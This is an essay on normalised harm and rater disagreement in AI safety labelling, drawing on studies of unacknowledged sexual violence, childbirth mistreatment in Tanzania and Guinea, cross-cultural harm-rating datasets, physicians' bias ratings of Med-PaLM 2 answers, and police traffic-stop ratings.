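Overly broad definitions are a less plausible explanation in studies of rape. Researchers call a rape unacknowledged when someone describes an experience that meets the definition but doesn't call it rape. *Nonconsensual Sexual Experience Acknowledgment* (2025) reports that about 60.4% of people with nonconsensual sexual experiences don't use the common labels for sexual violence. A 2016 meta-analysis by Laura Wilson and Katherine Miller found the same figure for rape. Individual estimates for sexual assault range from 30% to 88%, according to Lamarche and James-Hawkins's *It Happened to a Friend of Mine* (2020), so the figure must depend a good deal on whom researchers ask and how.

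Lamarche and James-Hawkins also report that people who don't acknowledge an assault suffer the same kinds of harm as those who do, including anxiety and depression, and that their problems last longer. This suggests that the assaults they don't acknowledge are not trivial. Other research is less consistent on whether the label itself makes a difference. According to *Mental health of victims of sexual violence in eastern Congo*, some studies found that women who called the experience rape recovered faster. Another found that they had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, though women with worse symptoms may be more likely to look for a name for what happened.

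### The same questions in a hospital and at home

Behaviour questions have a weakness of their own, because people's answers can depend on where they are when they hear them. Sando, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of disrespect and abuse during facility-based childbirth in urban Tanzania*, studied a crowded public hospital in Dar es Salaam, where two or three staff per shift handled about 60 births a day. Interviewers spoke to 1,914 women three to six hours after they had given birth, in a private room near the ward. They asked about each kind of mistreatment in turn, such as physical abuse or abandonment, and then about exactly what had happened. At this stage, 15% of women reported at least one kind. Four to six weeks later, interviewers asked 64 women the same questions at home, and 70% did. (The paper's table counts 50 women out of the 64, which would be 78%.)

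Both interviews used the same questions, so the rise can't come from replacing a label with a description in the wording. Nurse-midwives from outside the hospital had also watched 197 women during labour and birth, which gives a third set of figures for some of the same events.

| What staff did | Observers (197 women) | Women in hospital (1,914) | Women at home (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slapped her | no figure | 1% | 27% |
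| Shouted at her | no comparable figure | 2% | 38% |
| Left her uncovered | 58% (during delivery) | 1% | 48% |
| Did a vaginal examination without her consent | 81% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Didn't explain the findings of a general examination | no figure | 90% | 89% |

The size of the rise is uncertain. The home interviews reached only 64 of the 94 women who had both a first interview and an observer. Sando and colleagues call this group randomly selected, but each of these women had agreed to let a stranger watch her labour, and the observer's presence may have drawn her attention to how staff treated her. The paper doesn't give this group's hospital answers, so we don't know how many women changed their minds. An earlier study in rural Tanzania, which Sando and colleagues cite, found a much smaller rise, from 19.5% to 28.2%.

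Sando and colleagues suggest several reasons for the rise. Women who have just given birth are exhausted and relieved, and they may be polite, or uncomfortable about criticising staff while still in the building. The first interview may also have prompted them to think about their treatment. For slapping, the most likely reason seems to be that women kept quiet while in the hospital. A woman doesn't need a special concept to know that a nurse slapped her, and she is unlikely to have first noticed it a month later. Exhaustion can't have been the only reason, since 90% of the women were alert enough to report that staff hadn't explained the findings of an examination. They may have seen this as stating a fact about their stay rather than complaining.

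Observers recorded staff performing vaginal examinations without consent on 81% of women, but hardly any women reported this, even when asked at home, where they were willing to report slaps. Normalisation fits this pattern better than fear or tiredness, because a woman whom no nurse has ever asked for permission may not think of it as missing. Women may also have understood the question differently, or thought that coming to the hospital meant agreeing to be examined.

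Sando and colleagues similarly argue that the differences between women's reports and the observers' records indicate that many patients have come to see some forms of disrespect as normal. Savage and Castro (2017), in *Measuring mistreatment of women during childbirth*, describe a framework with a category for this, "normalized disrespect and abuse". It covers treatment that women accept but others condemn. It also includes treatment that carers accept but women condemn, where patients may see a harm that professionals have stopped noticing.

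### Illness in Kerala and Bihar

A similar problem affects health surveys, where doctors can sometimes check the answers. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, discuss a comparison by the economist Amartya Sen. Among Indian states, Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest lives, but its people also reported the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives were short and medical care was poor, reported the least. Americans reported the same diseases at even higher rates than people in Kerala. Sen argued that people with little education or medical care may see a treatable condition as natural. In 2018, Kerala still had 294 reported illnesses per 1,000 people, compared with 79 for India as a whole, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* (2024).

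Some of the difference may be real. People who live longer have more illnesses to report, and people near a clinic are more likely to learn what they have. Sen's explanation also seems to imply that, within India, people with less schooling should report less illness, but the survey evidence is mixed. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise a study by Subramanian and others that found people with less schooling reported more illness, and their own analysis of a 2014 survey found that poorer and less advantaged people did too. But *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023) describes Indian surveys in which wealthier people reported more illness even though mortality was higher among the poor.

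Studies with an independent measure of health are more informative. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. A low rate of reported illness therefore doesn't show that few people are ill. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many of these people may never have been tested for it. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) comes closer to Sen's point. It found that the region where older women lived affected how they perceived their health, even after accounting for objective signs of disability and ill health. Developers would find it much harder to check raters' reports this way, because harms such as humiliation have no diagnostic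 test.

### Judging somebody else's case

Several explanations for the gaps in these surveys matter much less for raters, because they judge other people's cases. A rater isn't recovering from childbirth or relying on a painful memory, and can call something rape without having to think of themselves as a victim. Raters have their own reasons to keep quiet, such as fear of losing work, but these come from the job rather than the harm.

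The narrow idea of what a word covers could carry over to raters. In *Blurred Ideas*, Keenan, von Hippel and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,700 employed people in Britain and Australia, each of whom read one short scenario. In one, a strategy analyst named Emma gives a presentation while male colleagues comment on how good she looks in her dress and her boss nods along. In others, a boss offers rewards for sex or threatens to punish a refusal. Participants rated the boss's behaviour from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 7, and then said whether it was sexual harassment.

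The mildest scenarios averaged about 1.8, so most people thought the behaviour was clearly wrong, but they were much less likely to label it sexual harassment. The study's statistical model implies that when Emma took offence, about 83% of women and 73% of men would call her boss's behaviour sexual harassment, compared with more than 99% of both for a threat. A rater who could only tick "sexual harassment" or "fine" would therefore sometimes tick "fine" for behaviour they disapproved of.

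In another version, Emma was flattered by the comments, and the implied figures fell to 56% and 42%. Keenan and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognise harassment, but they also define harassment as unwelcome conduct, so some people who said no may have applied the definition correctly. Keenan and colleagues also found that people in more senior jobs tended to see the boss's behaviour as less inappropriate and were more confident in their decision about the label. This matters to anyone who recruits experienced professionals as raters, although the experiment was not designed to test it.

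Two other studies tested directly whether people judge differently when the victim is somebody else. Clarke (2022), in *#Metoo or #Hertoo?*, gave about 380 American adults a scenario in which a manager touched an employee, leered and made sexual comments. The employee was a woman (Mary), a man (Mark) or the participant. Heterosexual men's agreement that this was sexual harassment averaged 4.62 out of 5 for Mary, but only 3.75 for Mark and 3.70 for themselves. The answers of heterosexual women, lesbians and gay men didn't differ significantly by victim. Each group had only about 30 people per version, but the heterosexual men's answers suggest that they knew what harassment was and applied the idea mainly to women.

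Lamarche and James-Hawkins asked young British women to imagine ambiguous sexual encounters as their own or as a friend's. In their first experiment, women who imagined a friend judged the man's behaviour to be slightly more coercive and inappropriate. Lamarche and James-Hawkins didn't find those differences when they repeated the experiment with 423 women. In both experiments, whether women imagined themselves or a friend didn't affect whether they thought the scenario described a rape.

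So people aren't reliably better at applying a label to someone else's case than to their own. Among Allan and Madden's students, 69% knew of hazing in groups other than their own, but that doesn't show that they judged those groups more strictly, because hundreds of students can hear about a single incident.

Several of the Danish interviewees, like Carmita Wood, felt uneasy long before they had a name for what was happening, and the unease led them to talk to someone. A rater may feel no such unease. Behaviour questions can partly make up for its absence, but only for acts that somebody has thought to list. In Dar es Salaam, interviewers also asked the women at home whether they had experienced any mistreatment they hadn't yet mentioned under one of the categories, and 59% said yes.

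## Do raters from different cultures and groups flag different harms?

People who didn't grow up with a harmful practice should find it easier to recognise the harm. If so, raters from different backgrounds should flag different items, and a developer could find some normalised harms by comparing their answers. Researchers have made many such comparisons since about 2021. They consistently find that background affects ratings, but the effects are often small, and it is hard to tell a rater who has got used to a harm from one who is less strict.

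### Beliefs and experiences

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how racist and how offensive they found 15 social media posts. Five of the posts were anti-Black, and in one of these the writer asked why there was no white history month. Another five were innocuous and written in African American English. The raters also answered questionnaires, one of which measured racist beliefs such as the denial that racial inequality exists.

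Raters who scored high on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.574, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and the posts in African American English as slightly more racist (0.089). The second correlation is tiny, but it suggests that these raters weren't just lenient about everything. The raters' own race made less difference. Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters scored them 3.59, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

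This is roughly what we would expect of a normalised harm. To someone who thinks racial inequality is over, a request for a white history month may sound reasonable. But the questionnaire and the rating task overlap a lot, so the strong correlation may show only that people apply their opinions consistently.

Raters' experience with toxic content also seems to matter. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Holding other traits constant, raters who had been targets of toxic content had 1.483 times the odds of flagging a comment, and those who had witnessed it had 0.780 times the odds. If a rater with neither experience flagged 20% of comments, an otherwise similar past target would flag about 27% and a past witness about 16%.

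This fits what Miranda Fricker's account led us to expect of people who have suffered a harm and people who have only watched it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that witnesses may excuse a comment because they have seen worse, as a cook from a brutal kitchen might.

However, the raters reported their experiences after rating the comments, and the survey asked about "toxic content" rather than particular acts. Someone with a broad idea of toxicity would probably flag more comments and also remember more of their own experiences as toxic. That could explain the result for targets but not the result for witnesses, since people with a broad idea of toxicity should also remember witnessing more of it.

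### From American crowds to 21 countries

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses chatbot conversations rather than social media posts. In these conversations, testers had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to rate all 350 conversations, and kept the ratings of 104 after excluding people who had worked carelessly. In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation. In 30% of the conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" while most of the recruited raters said "safe". The reverse happened in only 4%.

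A varied crowd can rate a lot of content as safe that specialists would flag. Some of this gap probably comes from company policy. The experts write the guidelines for raters, and one of the questions was whether the chatbot had promoted things like brands or celebrities, which the public has little reason to consider unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues also say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise caused by mistakes or poor task design.

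For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 4,554 English-language comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from the rest.

Raters could also choose "I do not understand this message". On average, those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose it for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. It seems unlikely that Americans and Australians understood the English worst, so they may have been more willing to admit that a comment made no sense to them. If willingness to choose that option varies by region, willingness to choose "extremely offensive" may too, even among raters who think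 the same of a comment.

### Eight datasets on one map

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, the most thorough analysis so far, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate papers for safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their demographics, such as age and gender. They found eight, including D3CODE and a second part of DICES, in which people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations.

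The researchers compared cultures across the datasets using a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. It places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and a say in public decisions. Neighbouring countries on the map form cultural zones, which don't always match geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

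Saakyan and colleagues then fitted a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of raters, items and groups at the same time:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_C Cᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Hᵢⱼ is the harm rating that rater i gives item j, and β₀ is a baseline. vⱼ is how harmful the item seems to raters in general, and uᵢ is how harshly rater i judges all items. Cᵢ is the rater's cultural zone, β_C is how far ratings from that zone tend to lie above or below the baseline, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains. For datasets with yes-or-no ratings, they used a version that predicts the odds of a yes.

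If culture explains why some raters are harsher than others, the spread of the uᵢ terms should shrink once the model includes the zones. Adding the zones shrank it by 5.08% on average across the eight datasets, while adding age, gender and ethnicity shrank it by 5.25%. When the model already included these demographics, adding the zones reduced the remaining spread by 4.64% on average, and the improvement was statistically significant in six of the eight datasets.

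So culture does affect ratings, but about 95% of the differences in harshness remain among raters from the same zone. The average reduction of 5% is probably a little high because it includes an 18.43% reduction from one dataset, CulturalFrames. Raters in each culture judged a separate set of images in that dataset, so the images themselves might explain some of the difference. Without CulturalFrames, the average reduction is about 3.2%.

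The formula's zone term raises or lowers all of a zone's ratings by the same amount. It can therefore show that raters in one zone are harsher overall, but not that they object to different things, which is a serious limitation for studying normalised harm.

### How one item in ten became "culturally sensitive"

To find out whether cultures object to different things, Saakyan and colleagues looked at individual items. They divided the map into four quadrants: secular and self-expression (I), secular and survival (II), traditional and survival (III), and traditional and self-expression (IV). They then searched for items that only one quadrant would consider unsafe, as follows:

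1. For each item, they counted how many raters in each quadrant had judged it unsafe. They ignored a quadrant if it had fewer than three raters for that item, or if its raters were all of one gender or age group (or one ethnicity, where the data allowed).
2. From these counts they estimated H, the probability that most people in the quadrant would judge the item unsafe. The method gives cautious estimates when there are few raters. If two out of three flag an item, H is only 0.69.
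3. They multiplied the quadrant's H by (1 − H) for each of the other quadrants. The result is the probability that this quadrant would judge the item unsafe while the others would pass it.
4. If the result was above 0.5 for one quadrant, they called the item culturally sensitive.

One example is a comment that wished Uganda well in fighting what it called violent homosexuality and grooming. In quadrant I, 11 of 15 raters judged it harmful, which gives an H of 0.96. In quadrant II, one of five did, which gives 0.11. The score for these two quadrants is 0.96 × 0.89, or about 0.86, so the comment easily qualifies.

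About 11% of the items in D3CODE qualified, as did 13% of those in DICES. Saakyan and colleagues put the overall figure at roughly 10% of all items rated, though in their conclusion they describe it as the share of unsafe items that were missed. They chose the 0.5 cut-off because they consider missed harms serious. With a cut-off of 0.7, the average falls from 10.5% to 3.4%, and with 0.9 it falls to 0.4%.

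Some of these items probably qualified by chance. If culture made no difference and every rater had a 50% chance of flagging an item, about 22% of items with three raters in each of two quadrants would still count as culturally sensitive. If each rater had only a 10% chance of flagging an item, the figure would be about 4%. More raters would reduce this problem for items that a clear majority would flag or pass, but not for items that divide people evenly, and Davani and colleagues chose half of the D3CODE comments because they were likely to provoke disagreement. Randomly shuffling the raters' countries and recalculating the scores would show how many items qualify by chance. Saakyan and colleagues report how the result changes with the cut-offs, but they don't report a test like this.

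Items could also be culturally sensitive because some groups of raters are stricter than others. The table shows how often the majority of raters in each quadrant judged a D3CODE comment unsafe, and how many comments only that quadrant's majority judged unsafe.

| Quadrant | Comments judged unsafe | Comments only this quadrant judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| I: secular, self-expression | 48% | 126 |
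| II: secular, survival | 37% | 12 |
| III: traditional, survival | 60% | 289 |
| IV: traditional, self-expression | 51% | 58 |

Quadrant III judged the most comments unsafe, and it was most often the only quadrant to judge a comment unsafe. Its raters may simply have been quicker to object to anything, which would produce this pattern. The way they used the scale could also produce it, because Saakyan and colleagues counted any rating above "not offensive at all" as unsafe. A rater who habitually avoids the bottom of a scale would therefore seem to find harm in every comment.

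But differences in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. Quadrant I was less strict than quadrant III, yet it flagged 126 comments that no other quadrant flagged. Unless most of those flags were due to luck, people in the two quadrants object to some different things.

How many flagged comments a developer would miss depends on which raters it leaves out. Without quadrant III, it would miss the 289 comments that only raters there flagged, about 6% of the total. If it hired only in quadrant I, it would miss at least 359 comments that raters in other quadrants judged unsafe, about 8%. That count excludes any comments that two or more of the other quadrants flagged but quadrant I didn't.

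### Can a language model stand in for the missing raters?

Recruiting people in all four quadrants is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether AI models could predict the ratings from each quadrant. They trained two small open models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on the human ratings. They gave two other models, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, a description of the values in each quadrant and asked them to answer as a rater from that quadrant would.

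On DICES and on CREHate, a hate-speech dataset, the models did better than a rule that called everything unsafe. On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants, they didn't consistently beat the rule, and for quadrants II and IV they did about as badly as the rule or worse. All four models were small or lightweight, so stronger ones may do better.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) had somewhat more success in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. They asked a model to answer as a person with particular demographic traits, and its ratings matched human ones moderately well. But they found that demographics predicted little about the ratings in DICES, so telling a model a rater's age and race may not help it much with safety judgements.

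Saakyan and colleagues also tried a more modest use, in which a model picks out culturally sensitive items to send to a wider pool of people. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of sensitive items a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Gemma scored 0.72, while calling every item sensitive would have scored 0.67. Models trained on D3CODE didn't work reliably on the other datasets, so a developer would probably have to pay for culturally varied ratings before training a model to save money on them. The training examples of safe content were comments that every quadrant had passed, so the model would learn to treat any harm they all missed as safe.

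### Harm to me and harm to others

Perhaps people flag more because they recognise attacks on their own group. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Just a strange pic*. They asked 637 people to each rate about 50 AI-generated images from 0 to 4, both for how harmful they found the image and for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
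|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

Every group of raters thought others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves, but this gap was larger for men than for women, and larger for white raters than for other raters. When Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, many of which showed women, the contrast between men and women hardly changed, falling from 0.155 to 0.140. After they removed 200 images about race or nationality, the contrast between white and other raters went from 0.071 to 0.074.

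So women's higher ratings didn't depend on seeing women in the pictures. Women may have found unpleasant images of all kinds more harmful, which would be a difference in strictness or taste rather than a special ability to recognise harm to women. But these were averages over many images, so women may still have recognised particular harms that men missed.

Asking raters to score an image both for themselves and for others may be more useful to developers than the result. If a man gives an image 0 for himself and 2 for others, he has noticed something people might object to, even though it doesn't bother him. If he gives it 0 for both, he may have overlooked the problem or thought it so normal that nobody would mind. A form that asked only for his own view would record 0 in both cases. His score for others is still a guess about unspecified people, and he may guess badly if he has spent decades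 in one workplace.

### What disagreement can and can't prove

When raters disagree, one sees a problem where another doesn't, or they judge the same problem differently. Either way, the disagreement gives a developer a reason to look again, but it doesn't show who is right. In D3CODE, one commenter called something disgusting and asked how many more decades the Catholic Church would need to wise up. None of the eight raters in quadrant I found this offensive, but all five in quadrant IV did. By the method's definition, leaving out quadrant IV would produce a false negative here, just as leaving out quadrant I would for the comment about Uganda. Many readers would think the objectors were right about one comment and oversensitive about the other, but they would disagree about which.

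A developer could avoid choosing between groups by treating an item as unsafe whenever any group objects. Saakyan and colleagues warn that this could make models refuse too many requests, or amount to censorship. They suggest instead adjusting a model for the place where people will use it. That would suit differences in manners or taste, but it would be a poor response to a normalised harm, because the model would learn to accept whatever people in each place already accept.

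The 10% figure also leaves out harms that every group of raters sees as normal, because those harms produce no disagreement between groups. Country is only a rough guide to what people have learned to accept. Two people from the same city may have very different ideas of how a boss can treat a trainee, but the method would put them in the same quadrant.

None of these datasets separates normalisation from differences in taste, strictness or use of the scale. That would require knowing whether a rater noticed the act, how strictly that rater judges unrelated items, and whether the act is common where the rater lives or works. Several studies have some information on one of these points. Sap and colleagues come closest on strictness, because the same raters were more lenient about one kind of post and slightly harsher about another. Kumar and colleagues asked about exposure, but only to toxic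 content in general. Wang and colleagues have a rough measure of whether raters noticed a problem.

A newer dataset, *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), at least separates harm from cultural offence. Teams in six Asian countries wrote questions to go with photographs, and local raters judged a sample of AI models' answers separately for safety and for cultural appropriateness, so they could mark an answer as inappropriate without calling it unsafe. In one example, a user shows the model a clock and asks whether to give it as a gift. Saying yes is safe but inappropriate in Chinese culture, where the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

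But the teams wrote about local laws and customs they already knew. A team in Taiwan can easily think of a question about giving someone a clock, because people there know that the gift causes offence. The team is much less likely to write about a harmful practice that nobody around them objects to, and if they did, raters from the same place might well approve the answer.

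## Do professionals miss the harms of their own profession?

Comparing raters by occupation may be a better way to find differences in what they have learned to accept than comparing them by country. Doctors, police officers and cooks spend years learning what is normal in their work, and AI companies now hire professionals as raters for that expertise. A doctor can spot a dangerous dose that most people would miss, but medical training may also have taught the doctor to accept practices that patients find harmful or that the profession later abandons.

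### Physicians, equity experts and the public

The closest test so far involves medical advice. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked three groups of people to look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model that Google introduced in 2023. The model is long out of date, so its answers are a poor guide to what current models write, but the study is still useful evidence about raters.

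Eleven of the raters were physicians in the United States, Britain and India. Nine were health equity experts, who work on unfair differences in health between groups and came from fields such as social work and epidemiology. The other 262 were Americans without medical training. Raters said whether each answer contained bias related to any aspect of identity, such as race, gender or income. The instructions gave examples of bias, including stereotypes, information that is wrong for some groups, and blaming people for things they can't control, such as having no clinic nearby. Raters who reported bias then chose from a list of six kinds.

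On 240 questions, some ordinary and some written to provoke biased answers, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. The public reported it more often than either group.

| Raters | Ratings that reported bias | Answers that most of the group's raters called biased |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 8% | 4 of 238 |
| Health equity experts | 22% | 19 of 238 |
| Members of the public | 43% | 50 of 238 |

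We would expect this if physicians had learned to accept some biased advice. But the public's ratings suggest that physicians and equity experts may also have set different thresholds for calling something bias. Among people aged 18 to 24, 68% of ratings reported bias, compared with 22% among people aged 65 or over. Nobody in either age group had medical training, yet the gap between them is much wider than the gap between physicians and equity experts.

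Agreement among members of the public about which answers were biased was also barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.02). Pfohl and colleagues suggest that people may have reported bias as a precaution when an answer called for expertise they didn't have.

The physicians' flags didn't overlap much either. The published agreement figures imply that when one physician reported bias in an answer, another did too only about one time in six, compared with a little under one in three for equity experts. A shared medical outlook can't fully explain why physicians passed answers in which another physician saw bias, though it could still explain the answers that every physician passed.

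### How the questions and the form changed the result

The gap between the two expert groups disappeared on EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions that Pfohl and colleagues put together to provoke biased answers. Physicians reported bias in 14.1% of the answers and equity experts in 12.6%.

The way the researchers built the collections probably helped the physicians. Just over half the questions came from two collections that started with 121 answers in which at least one physician had already reported bias. The researchers wrote new questions to provoke the same failures and had Med-PaLM 2 generate many more. Physicians reported more bias than equity experts did on the larger, machine-written collection. But equity experts were more likely than physicians to report that an answer was inaccurate for some groups or left them out on another collection, which the researchers based on a list of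 equity-related harms. A developer that builds its tests from failures its own raters have spotted may get reassuring results because the tests will contain few of the harms those raters miss.

Those 121 answers also suggest that the wording of the form matters a lot. They came from an early round in which three physicians rated each answer to the same 240 questions on a draft of the form. At least one physician reported bias in at least half of the answers. On the final form, physicians reported bias only 56 times in total, so they flagged at most 56 answers. The draft's list of biases included advice that was "inappropriately generalized or contextualized", which could cover almost any weak answer. If different physicians did the two rounds, that could explain part of the drop. Even so, revising the form may have changed the physicians' results about as much as replacing them with equity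 experts would have.

In Google's earlier studies of these models, physicians from the same pool answered a single question about bias: whether anything in the answer was inapplicable or inaccurate for a particular demographic group. Pfohl and colleagues report substantially more bias with their detailed form, on both ordinary and provocative questions. The detailed form plausibly catches bias that the single question missed, since a doctor might read a stereotype and find nothing medically inaccurate in it. However, the earlier bias question was one of twelve, whereas raters in the new study looked only for bias. They may have looked harder, or reported bias when an answer was simply bad.

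For each of 1,061 ordinary health questions, raters also compared an answer from Med-PaLM 2 with one from its predecessor and said which was more biased. Physicians called 96% of the pairs ties, compared with 79% for equity experts. A reward model trained on the physicians' choices would have learned almost nothing about bias.

Another comparison paired Med-PaLM 2's answers with answers written by physicians. Physician raters and equity experts both preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to these more often than to the older model's, and the effect was stronger among equity experts. The physician raters evidently saw some bias in their colleagues' advice, though less than the equity experts did.

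### A formula that made Black patients look healthier

Nine questions about race and medicine are the most useful part of the study for judging whether raters missed a particular accepted practice, since overall rates of bias can't show that. Physicians had written the questions for an earlier paper to find out whether chatbots repeat old misconceptions. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each of Med-PaLM 2's answers, and no more than three of the five raters in either group reported bias in any answer.

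Two of the questions were about kidneys. Doctors judge kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. A high level suggests that the kidneys are failing. A formula uses the level, along with age and sex, to estimate the kidneys' filtration rate. For about two decades, the standard American formulas also multiplied the estimate for Black patients by a race coefficient, which was about 1.2 in the older formula and 1.159 in the one that replaced it in 2009. In the research behind the formulas, Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. Doctors usually explained this by saying that Black people had more muscle, although the evidence for that was weak.

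The coefficient could delay treatment. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20. Suppose a white patient's blood test gives an estimate of 18. A Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level would get 20.9 under the 2009 formula, and would have to become sicker to qualify.

In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that left race out. Not all doctors had seen the old formula as harmful. A higher estimate could help a patient qualify for a full dose of some drugs, and some specialists worried that estimates for Black patients would become less accurate without the race coefficient.

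Med-PaLM 2 appeared two years after the recommendation. When the researchers asked it how to calculate the filtration rate, it still gave a formula that multiplied the result by 1.210 for Black patients, and it got some of the other numbers wrong. Most raters reported no bias in the answers that relied on such formulas.

The physicians had practised for 6 to 20 years after specialist training, so those who learned the formula as students or residents would have learned it with the coefficient. A physician who still used the coefficient would have thought the answer normal and ticked "no bias". One who knew the formula had changed might have ticked it too, judging the answer out of date rather than biased. Others may have ticked it because they missed the few characters at the end of the equation, since physicians spent a median of about 65 seconds on each item.

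Equity experts did not reliably catch the coefficient either, even though they specialized in bias in health care. But five of the nine also had medical training, so most of them were not outsiders to medicine. Members of the public didn't rate these questions, though someone who had never seen the formula might have asked why it mentioned race.

### Thicker skin

Another of Med-PaLM 2's answers claimed that Black people have thicker skin than white people. Only one of the five physicians and one of the five equity experts reported bias. The others are unlikely to have overlooked the claim, because the question was about skin thickness and most of the answer repeated the misconception.

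In 2016, the psychologist Kelly Hoffman and colleagues gave 222 white medical students and residents at the University of Virginia a list of statements about biological differences between Black and white people. About half rated at least one of the false statements as possibly, probably or definitely true. Forty percent of first-year students and 25% of residents gave one of those ratings to the false statement that Black people have thicker skin than white people.

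The trainees also read two mock cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, and rated how much pain each was in. Those who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's, and their treatment recommendations were less accurate. The study shows how a false belief about bodies can lead to worse care without obvious hostility, though it used written cases at one university and didn't measure how the trainees treated real patients.

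Medical training doesn't seem to have taught the trainees this belief. It was more common among the white adults Hoffman and colleagues recruited online, at 58%, than among the trainees, and residents held it less often than first-year students. Many trainees apparently arrived with the belief, and medical school corrected it for only some of them.

If the raters were like Hoffman's residents, about one in four would have believed the claim, but four in five passed the answer. With only five raters in each group, the difference could be luck. Some raters may also have thought the claim was wrong but considered it an anatomical error rather than bias.

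### Traffic stops in Los Angeles

In policing, researchers can compare how former officers and people who have been arrested judge the same encounter. Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, using body-camera recordings from the Los Angeles Police Department. Their 27 raters worked mainly from transcripts and scored how respectful the officer and the driver had been, from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful). Five had worked in law enforcement, two had been arrested or jailed, and 20 were residents with neither experience.

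The researchers compared each group's scores with those of the 20 other residents, adjusting for characteristics such as the race and gender of the people in the recording.

| Raters | Score for officers | Score for drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated (5 people) | 0.53 higher | 0.84 higher |
| Arrested or jailed (2 people) | 0.55 higher | 0.17 higher (not significant) |

Former officers scored officers higher, as we would expect if they had grown used to brusque policing. But they raised drivers' scores by even more, so they may just have been generous raters. They may also have met far ruder drivers during their careers, which would make an ordinary driver seem polite. Professional knowledge could also explain the officers' higher scores, since an order to keep both hands on the wheel may sound rude to most people, but a former officer knows it is a safety routine.

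The result for raters who had been arrested or jailed is more surprising. Kumar and colleagues found that people who had been targets of toxic content were more likely to flag it, but these raters were less harsh on the police than other residents were. Perhaps they had been through much worse stops and judged these ones by comparison. That would fit their scores for drivers, which were close to the other residents'.

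Two people are too few to support a broad conclusion, however. They produced 190 of the study's 1,362 sets of ratings, which is plenty of evidence about their own opinions but very little about those of other people who have been arrested. They were also probably unusual, because security rules required all the rating to take place at police headquarters, and somebody with a deep grievance against the department might not have applied for the job.

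The raters' race, gender and age didn't significantly predict their scores. Golazizian and colleagues conclude that experience of the justice system matters more than demographics. With 27 raters, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of race or age.

### What mothers and maternity staff accept

In the traffic stops, neither kind of experience made raters harsher on the police. Research on childbirth in Guinea also contradicts the simple idea that professionals accept a harm while the people who suffer it object.

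In *A qualitative study of women's and health providers' attitudes* (2017), Balde, Bangoura and colleagues described four kinds of mistreatment and asked mothers and hospital staff in two towns whether each could ever be acceptable. They interviewed 40 women individually and 69 in groups, along with 18 doctors, nurses and midwives and six administrators.

| What the member of staff does | Mothers | Maternity staff |
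|---|---|---|
| Pinches or slaps a woman in labour | About a quarter accepted it in some circumstances | Nobody described a circumstance in which it was acceptable |
| Shouts at her | About half accepted it in some circumstances | A small minority did |
| Refuses to help her | Nobody accepted it | Nobody accepted it |
| Forces her to give birth on the floor | A small minority accepted it in some circumstances | They considered it wrong, but would move a mattress to the floor if she asked |

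Women who accepted slapping mostly saw it as a way to save the baby. Their examples of when it was acceptable included a woman crossing her legs during the birth, but also a woman being rude or too noisy. "If you do not keep quiet, they will slap you," one said. Some women said they would forgive a midwife who slapped them because their own behaviour would have caused it. A 52-year-old doctor accepted shouting but not hitting, and would shout only at a woman who closed her legs when the baby was coming.

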